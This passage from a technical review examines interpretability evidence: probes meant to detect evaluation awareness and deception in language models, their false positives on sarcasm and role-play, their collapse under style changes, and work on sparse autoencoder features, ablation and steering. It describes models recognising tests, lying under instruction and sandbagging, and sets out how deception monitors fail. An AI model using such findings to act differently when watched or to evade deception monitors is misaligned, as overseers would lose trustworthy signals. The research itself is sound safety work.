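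The result was different for prompts from new collections: the paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although people wrote them to test models. This does not prove that the model recognised the prompts as tests and the probe missed it, because a bare harmful request may not look like a test. Devbunova cites earlier probes, trained on other data, that consistently classified safety benchmarks as evaluation. A stricter experiment would fill all four cells with prompts from several collections and keep some collections entirely for testing.

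### Pairs that differ only in framing

Another way to control for format is to build the probe from matched prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that Hua and colleagues wrote. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in the same style and at about the same length, but one is framed as ordinary use, for example with "You are talking to a real user:", and the other as a test, with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe's direction, v, is the mean last-token activation on the ordinary prompts minus the mean on the evaluation prompts, scaled to length 1. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with v, and a low score classifies the prompt as an evaluation.

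Matching keeps length, topic and layout from determining the direction, which answers the objection about benchmark format. But the wording that announces an evaluation still differs in every pair, and in the example the listener also changes from a person to an AI. When being tested, talking to an AI and the word "evaluator" always occur together, the pairs can't show which of them the direction represents.

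Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on prompts without such announcements. They compared 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe, with 100 real user messages from WildChat. In each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. A direction that detected only the word "evaluator" probably wouldn't separate them this well.

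The two test collections, MASK and WildChat, differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They think surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction, v, because the training pairs hold those features fixed. Matching the pairs prevents the probe from learning these features from them, but v can still be sensitive to the features in other text. Suppose v has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction for role-play instructions. If MASK and WildChat differ by 10 units along that direction, their average scores will differ by 2 units even if the model infers nothing about evaluation.

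The study's control uses random directions, whose AUC averaged about 0.5. That average would be near 0.5 even if individual random directions separated the collections well, because reversing a direction changes an AUC of a into 1 − a, and a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, since it means arbitrary directions don't separate the collections. A stricter control would be a direction built from 16 pairs that differ in something unrelated to evaluation, such as formality. A classifier that uses only the text would also show how much of the separation requires the model's activations.

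The results also varied between layers and benchmarks. The best layer was the one with the highest AUC on the test prompts, and several layers scored below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. In the Nemotron model, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. Heidari and colleagues infer that, along this direction, MASK falls on the opposite side of ordinary messages from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks used to calibrate the sign. If the direction represented evaluation in general, all three benchmarks should fall on the same side.

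They also checked whether models mentioned being tested more often on prompts that the probe scored as more evaluation-like. A language model judged three generations for each of 1,000 MASK prompts and found no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's generations. The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, because a model may represent something without mentioning it, but the generated text doesn't corroborate the probe's scores for individual prompts.

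The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depended on the judge's instructions. In the fine-tuned Olmo models, the original judge found some awareness in 3–6% of generations, while a judge with looser instructions found it in 57–67%. In most of the disagreements that Heidari and colleagues read, the model reasoned about its assigned role without mentioning a test.

Pushing a model's activations towards the evaluation side of v made it mention evaluation more often. For Qwen3-8B, the average judge score rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, as with amplifying a feature for the word "wait", a direction tied to words about evaluators could have the same effect as one that represents being tested.

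Heidari and colleagues note that 2025 and 2026 safety documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discuss evaluation awareness. Anthropic documented one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results seemed unreliable. The evaluator relied on what the model wrote, so the decision doesn't depend on whether a probe direction or a feature label is correct.

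### Honest text that resembles deception

Many deception probes also use matched pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a model processes the same factual statement after being told to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict the instruction from the model's activations on the statement, excluding the last five tokens so that the statement remains unfinished.

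The statement's wording is identical in the two classes, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart, but the probe can use anything the instruction leaves in the activations. Probes of this kind had reached AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing a test.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes detect an intention to mislead by running them on honest text that resembles deception. They used two of the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on the instruction pairs and one on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In the new texts, the model says something false or repeats a lie, but does so openly as part of the task, so any text that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

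| Honest text | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A "wrong answers only" game | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a lying character's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien describing Earth | below 36% | below 36% |
| Paraphrasing or translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

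Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect intent to deceive, and suggest that they may instead respond to role-play, factual errors, or text related to deception. The instruction-pair probe almost never fired on the peasant texts, in which a peasant says false things about evil spirits but believes them. Sarcasm, the game and the recital all require a statement that the speaker knows is untrue. This probe may therefore track a request to say something untrue, which is close to its training contrast. Such requests are often part of deception, but they also occur when nobody is misled, as in the game.

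The low rates for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. The probes might be responding to the task, since translating a lie and reciting one produce similar words but different rates. Neutral commentary could also lower the scores, because the model surrounds the paraphrase or translation with it in the published examples, and the researchers average the probe's score over all tokens of the answer.

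A probe's false positive rate depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. If every sarcastic remark scored 2 and every real lie scored 5, a threshold of 1 would give a false positive rate of 100%, but a threshold of 3 would flag every lie and no sarcastic remarks. The stress tests contain only honest text, so they can't rule out this possibility. Computing the AUC between these texts and real lies would show how reliably the probe ranks lies higher. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

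Natarajan and colleagues saw similar errors in Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline probe, trained with the usual honest-or-deceptive instruction, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer about software problems in Boeing aircraft that a model gave while playing a company spokesperson. A probe trained with an instruction about overt lies classified that answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may treat an answer as deceptive when it departs from what the role calls for, even if it is true.

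### Instructions to lie and actual lies

Models sometimes tell the truth when instructed to lie, so researchers can study the instruction separately from the lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction, so it may not have lied.

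On these data, probes of the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 1.000 when the deceptive examples contained a lie and 0.998 when they contained a correct answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999. The probes therefore detect the deceptive instruction whether or not a lie follows. Kumar notes that they could still be detecting an intention to deceive, and that such probes might be useful for monitoring such intentions.

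However, a monitor that can read the system prompt doesn't need a probe to find an explicit instruction to lie. The probe would be more useful when a model deceives without being told to, and the data contain no such cases. Kumar acknowledges that settling the matter would take examples of deception not induced by a system prompt.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect deceptive intent instead of content. Their evidence comes from 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

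That inference is doubtful because the two classes differ only in the instruction. Changing the instruction changes what the probe learns to separate, whereas changing the facts alters both classes in the same way. A probe that detected only lingering traces of the word "deceptive" would also depend heavily on the instruction and very little on the facts.

### Text-only baselines and changes of style

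A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier is better evidence that the activations contribute something. Kumar compared the probes, which had AUCs of 0.998 or above, with a logistic regression on weighted word counts, which had an AUC between about 0.48 and 0.56. The classes have different system prompts, so word counts that included the prompts would easily have separated them. The baseline must therefore have used only the answers or other text common to both classes.

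The comparison shows that the probe's success doesn't come from the individual words in the answers. But activations at the end of an answer can also contain information about the system prompt, which the baseline wasn't given. A fairer comparison would give both classifiers the same text and use examples whose prompts don't reveal the label.

Kumar also tested whether the probe's signal only reflected the model's uncertainty, since a lying model may spread its predictions more evenly over possible next tokens. Across three datasets and four models, removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain the signal.

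Changing the style of the answers had a much larger effect. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, robot and poet. The average AUC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.98 in both models. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data and isn't inevitable in larger models.

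The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. In the experiment with added styles, Kumar used layer 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any added styles already had an average AUC of 0.92 across the eight styles, so most of the apparent recovery from 0.49 came with the change of layer. The added examples brought a smaller but still useful gain, raising the average on the four unseen styles from 0.92 to 0.98.

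These results are the most favourable evidence in Kumar's study, because the probe kept working in styles absent from its training data. It must have used something more stable than the style of the original answers. That signal could still be the instruction to deceive, since the probe detected the instruction even when the model answered truthfully.

### One direction for several kinds of deception

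Even a probe that still works after a change of style may fail on another kind of lie. Kumar trained probes on three datasets and tested each probe on all three. The first dataset contains the factual answers under honest and deceptive system prompts. In the second, the model plays characters who deceive. In the third, taken from MASK, the model's answer contradicts an estimate of what it believes. The table gives the AUCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

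| Training data | Factual answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some of these probes perform at chance on the new data. But a probe with an AUC of 0.15 usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies, and reversing the sign of all its weights would raise the AUC to 0.85. The activations therefore contain information about the new labels, but the probe's weights have the wrong sign.

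Kumar cites these failures and an experiment with principal components as evidence against a single deception direction. The poor transfer between datasets is evidence for more than one direction, but the experiment is not. It used only the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and got AUCs of 0.61 to 0.80. That direction need not be the one that best separates the classes. The ordinary probe also projects every activation onto one direction, its weight vector, and it was nearly perfect within each dataset.

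Natarajan and colleagues tried to find instructions that transfer better. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery, plus other variations, and tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets. The probe built with the usual instruction had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797.

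Choosing the best probe by its test score exaggerates the gain, so they also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated 16 datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the top three on 8 of them, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the baseline on 12.

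Matching a probe to the expected kind of deception therefore seems to help, though less reliably than one might infer from the average of 0.797. Several probes also did well on datasets meant for other probes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes may share a general signal of deceptive intent. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and choose probes accordingly.

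Probes may transfer poorly between datasets because the model represents different kinds of deception differently, or because each probe learned cues peculiar to its own dataset. High accuracy within a dataset fits both explanations. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe that Natarajan and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples had an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest. To separate the explanations, researchers could write the same kind of lie in several formats and several kinds of lie in the same format. A probe whose results depend on the format, whatever the kind of lie, would have learned a cue from its dataset.

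### Sparse features on the same problem

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether sparse features transfer better than dense activations. They used one layer of Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with 131,072 features. The training examples covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the four test sets contained other kinds of lie. These are the AUCs of the logistic regression probes:

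| Lie in the test set | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Both probes beat chance by a useful margin only on the first set. The average was 0.50 for the dense probe and 0.48 for the sparse one, a difference too small to mean much without significance tests. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on half of each test set, using activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" On the other half, the AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for both dense and sparse probes. The sparse features therefore contained some information about these lies, but the probes trained on other lies didn't use it successfully.

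The failure on denials of hazardous knowledge was even clearer in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where dense logistic probes had AUCs of 0.13 and 0.14 at the two layers tested. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is reversed when it falsely denies dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probes respond to how much an answer claims. Fabrications make specific claims, so a probe could learn to associate such claims with lying. It would then rank a false denial, which claims only that the model doesn't know, as more honest than a truthful admission of knowledge.

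The sparse probe in this comparison could use all the features, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a margin of 16 selected features would transfer. Moustafa and colleagues leave closer study of the features to later work. A useful next step would be to list the features that contribute most to the scores of false denials and test them on honest denials. If a feature for phrases such as "I don't know" has a large negative weight and lowers the score equally for both kinds of denial, that would explain why the probe ranks these lies as honest.

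## Removing features to see what a score depends on

If a feature for phrases such as "I don't know" makes a probe rank false denials as honest, removing that feature from the probe should raise the denials' scores. Ablation means setting a feature to zero to see what changes. It tests whether a score depends on the feature, which, as with suppressors, is a separate question from what the feature means.

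### Three interventions

Researchers can remove a feature from the probe, remove it from the model's computation, or add its direction to the model's activations. These interventions are easy to confuse, but they test different things.

Removing a feature from the probe deletes its term wᵢfᵢ from the margin and does not change the model. In the invented anger probe, removing the exclamation mark feature lowers the birthday message's margin from 1.0 to −0.8, while the abusive complaint's margin stays at 1.0. The researcher can also refit the remaining weights, as Bricken and colleagues did after removing the academic-formatting feature. Refitting may let other features supply the same information, so unchanged accuracy shows only that the feature was replaceable.

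To remove a feature from the model's computation, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

and runs the remaining layers on h′. If the model's output changes, later layers were using something the feature contributed. The score of any probe at a later layer can change too.

Steering adds the direction instead:

h′ = h + s dᵢ

where s sets the strength. Researchers often steer on text where the feature was at zero, so the result shows what the direction can cause when someone forces it on the model.

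Removing a direction that a probe relies on doesn't always change the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed probe directions from three models to see whether the models would flip their answers less often. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although even the lower score was significantly better than chance. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a direction is likely to affect behaviour only if its probe score is well above the level of statistical significance, but it doesn't propose a general threshold from three models.

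The direction of a probe's weights is also a poor guide to which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a dense probe for true and false statements into sparse features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction. One likely reason is that a closely aligned feature has little effect if it rarely activates.

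### SHIFT on short biographies

A classifier can match every label in a dataset and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every profession right by detecting gender. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

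A linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, was right 61.9% of the time on the balanced test set (63% in another version of the paper). It answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4% of the time. These figures imply it classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

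To correct the classifier, Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They first looked for the sparse features that affected the classifier most, at several places in the model. For each feature, they estimated

effect = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x), where m = −log p(correct label)

A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effect from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

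This gave 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected each one by reading the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero inside the model, so neither the later layers nor the classifier could use them. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

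| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four gender-profession combinations has the lowest accuracy. By the same arithmetic as before, SHIFT without further training raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses by about 60 points, to 84.5%, and lowered it on the other two groups by about 7 points. Further training on biased data didn't bring the gender bias back, presumably because the features that carried most of it were still set to zero.

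Choosing features by human judgment worked at least as well here as choosing them with gender labels, which is the strongest evidence for the method. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

The experiment tests the 55 judgments as a group, so the result would look much the same if some of the features had little to do with gender. The experiment also doesn't show whether the features that mattered represent gender or just words such as "she".

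### Whether the biographies need an SAE

A critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, tested that last possibility. Ten of the 55 features came from an SAE placed just after the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so these features can respond only to particular tokens. Removing only these ten worked nearly as well as removing all 55, as an appendix to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had also reported.

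The critique also tried a method without an SAE, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the biased set.

| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Remove only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
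| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

The 93.7% is slightly higher than SHIFT's best result, but it comes from a different layer. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues placed their classifier, deleting words did worse than SHIFT with further training, but the comparison at layer 1 shows that a simple edit to the text can solve the task. In another model, token embeddings averaged over the text were enough for a probe. With gendered words deleted, the probe scored 92.7% when trained on biased biographies, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced ones, though this result is from a single random seed.

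According to the critique, the problem is the dataset, not SHIFT. A few words carry most of the information about gender in these biographies, so an SAE that had learned only word detectors would pass the test. To delete the words, someone must also know that gender is the unwanted cue and which words express it, whereas SHIFT is meant to work when nobody has identified the cue in advance.

A better test would use a cue that no list of words can remove. For example, a reward model might score answers that look good to the user higher than answers that do what the user wants. The critique suggests using SHIFT to make reward models less sycophantic, or to improve a deception probe in a setting where ordinary probes have known results.

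### Automated tests on other data

Later tests replace the human judge so that researchers can compare many SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes one called spurious correlation removal. Besides the biased classifier, the researchers train a probe to predict the unwanted cue, such as gender. They remove the features that contribute most to that probe and measure how much the biased classifier improves. As Zhu and colleagues give it, the score is

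(A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before)

where the first two accuracies are the biased classifier's after and before ablation, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means complete repair. With the accuracies from the biographies, SHIFT without further training would score about 0.86, and removing only the ten embedding features about 0.76.

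Besides biographies, researchers have run the test on Amazon reviews to try to separate a review's sentiment from the product's category. A category such as books is harder to delete from a text than a pronoun, because many different words reveal it.

The automated test drops the most interesting part of SHIFT, a person's judgment of the feature labels. It trains a probe for the cue, which requires data already labeled for the cue, so it can't show whether someone reading the feature labels would have found it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* kept a version of this step by having a language model reject features that didn't look relevant to the cue. SAEs' scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made only a moderate difference to how the SAEs compared. The test without the filter is therefore a reasonable way to compare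 SAEs, but it provides little evidence about the value of the feature labels.

Another automated test, used by Leask and colleagues, checks for side effects using several classes and a separate probe for each. Removing the features selected for one class should make that class's probe less accurate without affecting the other probes. If every probe becomes less accurate, the features carry information that the classes share.

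*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to images, where the cue can't be removed by deleting words. It removes features that are more active on average when the unwanted cue is present, and chooses the cut-off by weighing gains for the worst-performing group against losses for the others. This also requires labels for the cue. Researchers still use spurious correlation removal to compare SAEs. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a new training method beat the standard one on this task at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M.

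The critique considers the follow-up results promising but the settings still fairly artificial. It found no study that tried to separate concepts whose confusion would matter for safety.

### Features for single words

If a sparse feature detects one particular word, its meaning is easy to check, so researchers can focus on whether the model uses it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using models from the Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 families. They removed each feature from the model's computation wherever it fired and measured the change in its token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength from the same sparse autoencoder.

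Removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one SAE. Part of this effect comes from how Cho and colleagues chose the features, which was to look for decoder directions close to a token's embedding. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so subtracting such a direction tends to lower that token's score. They therefore repeated the test against features with equally close alignment, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

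The effects are small on average. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, removing a feature lowered the logit by 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.262 reduces the token's odds by about 23% if nothing else changes. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun changed the logit by more than 0.1 only 13% of the time, compared with 58% for a number feature. Removals in early layers did more damage to later layers, while removals in late layers changed the output more directly.

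The logit is also a narrow measure of use. The feature fires where the word has just appeared, so the test measures how strongly the model predicts that the same word will come next. A model could use the word to compute the sentence's meaning without that score changing much.

The rest of the activation often makes up for a missing feature. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output scoring directly to the activation at the same layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope collection and 62–71% of those from GemmaScope in the two Gemma 2 models. Removing a feature can therefore have little effect even when the model uses the information it carries, because other features carry it too. If either of two features is enough for a later step, the effect may appear only when both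 are removed.

Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to how developers train the SAEs. That is hard to establish, because the LlamaScope SAEs are for Llama-based models and the others are not. Two kinds of SAE for the same Gemma models also differed, so the choice of SAE seems to matter, but comparing the collections can't show how much.

A causal effect doesn't show whether a sparse probe has found a concept or a surface cue. These features are word detectors by definition, and the model's output still depends on them.

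### What a feature reads and writes

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) started from the weights of the SAE and the model rather than from the texts that activate a feature. Multiplying the encoder vector eᵢ, which reads from the activation, by every token's embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder direction dᵢ, which writes back to the activation, by the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, after normalisation, shows which tokens the feature makes more likely.

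The two lists can differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, features with a coherent list of input tokens are common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third. Features with a coherent list of output tokens are nearly absent at the start and make up more than half of the features in the last layer.

Liu and Deng classified about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models as coherent on the output side. This share depends on their thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer for each of three criteria. It is weak evidence of how many features are meaningful, because a meaningful feature, such as one for anger, could promote many unrelated words.

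Liu and Deng tested the output lists by ablation. For each of 100 features per layer, they removed the feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the token at the top of its list. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a matched feature without a coherent list. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, much larger than the averages for single-token features. One reason is probably that Liu and Deng used each feature's strongest activation, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where a feature fired.

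Other features affect what the model attends to. An attention layer matches a query from one token with keys from earlier tokens, and a feature's decoder direction can change either one. Removing features identified from the weights as important to queries changed attention more than removing matched features did, with a median ratio of at least 43. For keys, the median ratio was at least 9. A label based on the texts that activate such a feature could be accurate, but it wouldn't describe the feature's effect on attention.

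### Flipping the signs of raw activations

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a similar split between reading and writing without using an SAE. For each concept, they collected tokens that express it and kept the raw coordinates of the activation vector whose signs best distinguished those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. Across 175 concepts such as animals, emotions and professions, the average AUC on single tokens was above 0.99 in each of four language models. In running text, the average was between 0.82 and 0.96.

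They then changed the signs while the model was running. Flipping a concept's coordinates away from their expected signs lowered the logits of the concept's tokens by 5 to 22 on average, while flipping random coordinates had no effect. Flipping a sign changes a coordinate more than ablation does, and twice as much if the magnitude stays the same (from 3 to −3 rather than from 3 to 0).

The effect appeared only after roughly 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped. Someone who flipped them one at a time would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the model didn't use any of them. Removing sparse features one at a time could mislead in the same way.

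Forcing the coordinates towards the expected signs did not promote the concept. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that most already had those signs, so there was little to change. They instead promoted the concept with a different pattern, taken from the vectors that score its tokens as outputs. Adding this pattern to the input of the attention layers' output step made the concept appear in fluent text 60–77% of the time. A coordinate's importance for detection barely correlated with its importance for promotion (rank correlation 0.01 to 0.11).

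These signs belong to coordinates of the activation itself, so they differ from the signed weights of a sparse probe, which are part of the classifier. Nalagatla and colleagues measured suppression only in the logits, so they haven't shown that flipping signs keeps a concept out of generated text.

### What steering shows about detection

A feature can detect something reliably and still be useless for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its decoder direction promotes. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when the researcher amplifies the feature. Few features scored high on both.

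One feature fires strongly on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The failed steering is not evidence against the label, because the feature does detect the word and a probe could use it to do so.

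Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. In Arad and colleagues' own runs on a standard test, a strict cut-off raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.

Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the directions of neighbouring features partly predict how strongly a feature needs amplifying. In the deeper layers, the required strength often exceeded the range they tested. A failed attempt may therefore reflect how the SAE's directions are arranged or the limited range of strengths tested.

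Some good detectors may have no direct influence on the model's behavior. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering several models with directions that detect hallucinations had a 0% success rate, and infers that these directions correlate with the process behind a hallucination but don't drive it. A correlate can be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, provided the correlation holds in the texts it is used on.

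*Not Just RLHF* (2026) examined sparse features in a model under pressure from a jury of supposed peers. Features that became less active under pressure accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, while those that became more active had almost none. The test used only 50 questions, but it shows how someone who looked only for features that rise with pressure could find good detectors and miss the features that affect the model's answer.

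Successful steering doesn't confirm a label either, because it shows what a direction causes, while a probe depends on when the feature fires. In one example from Arad and colleagues, a feature tied to the word "contact" makes the model write "lenses" over and over. Someone who labelled it from the steered text would call it a feature for lenses and misread its weight in a probe. Another feature makes the model write about hair, but its input score is zero, meaning that the tokens that activate it most are not words for hair. Steering can also work through a surface cue, as Ma and colleagues argued it does when a feature for "wait" is amplified.

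Even after a successful ablation, the features' labels can remain uncertain. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that evidence about a group of directions doesn't determine what each direction means. In the earlier example, two SAEs cover the same plane, one with features a and b and the other with u and v. Removing the whole plane from the activations changes the model's output in the same way for both SAEs, so the experiment can't show whether a and b or u and v are the right features to name.
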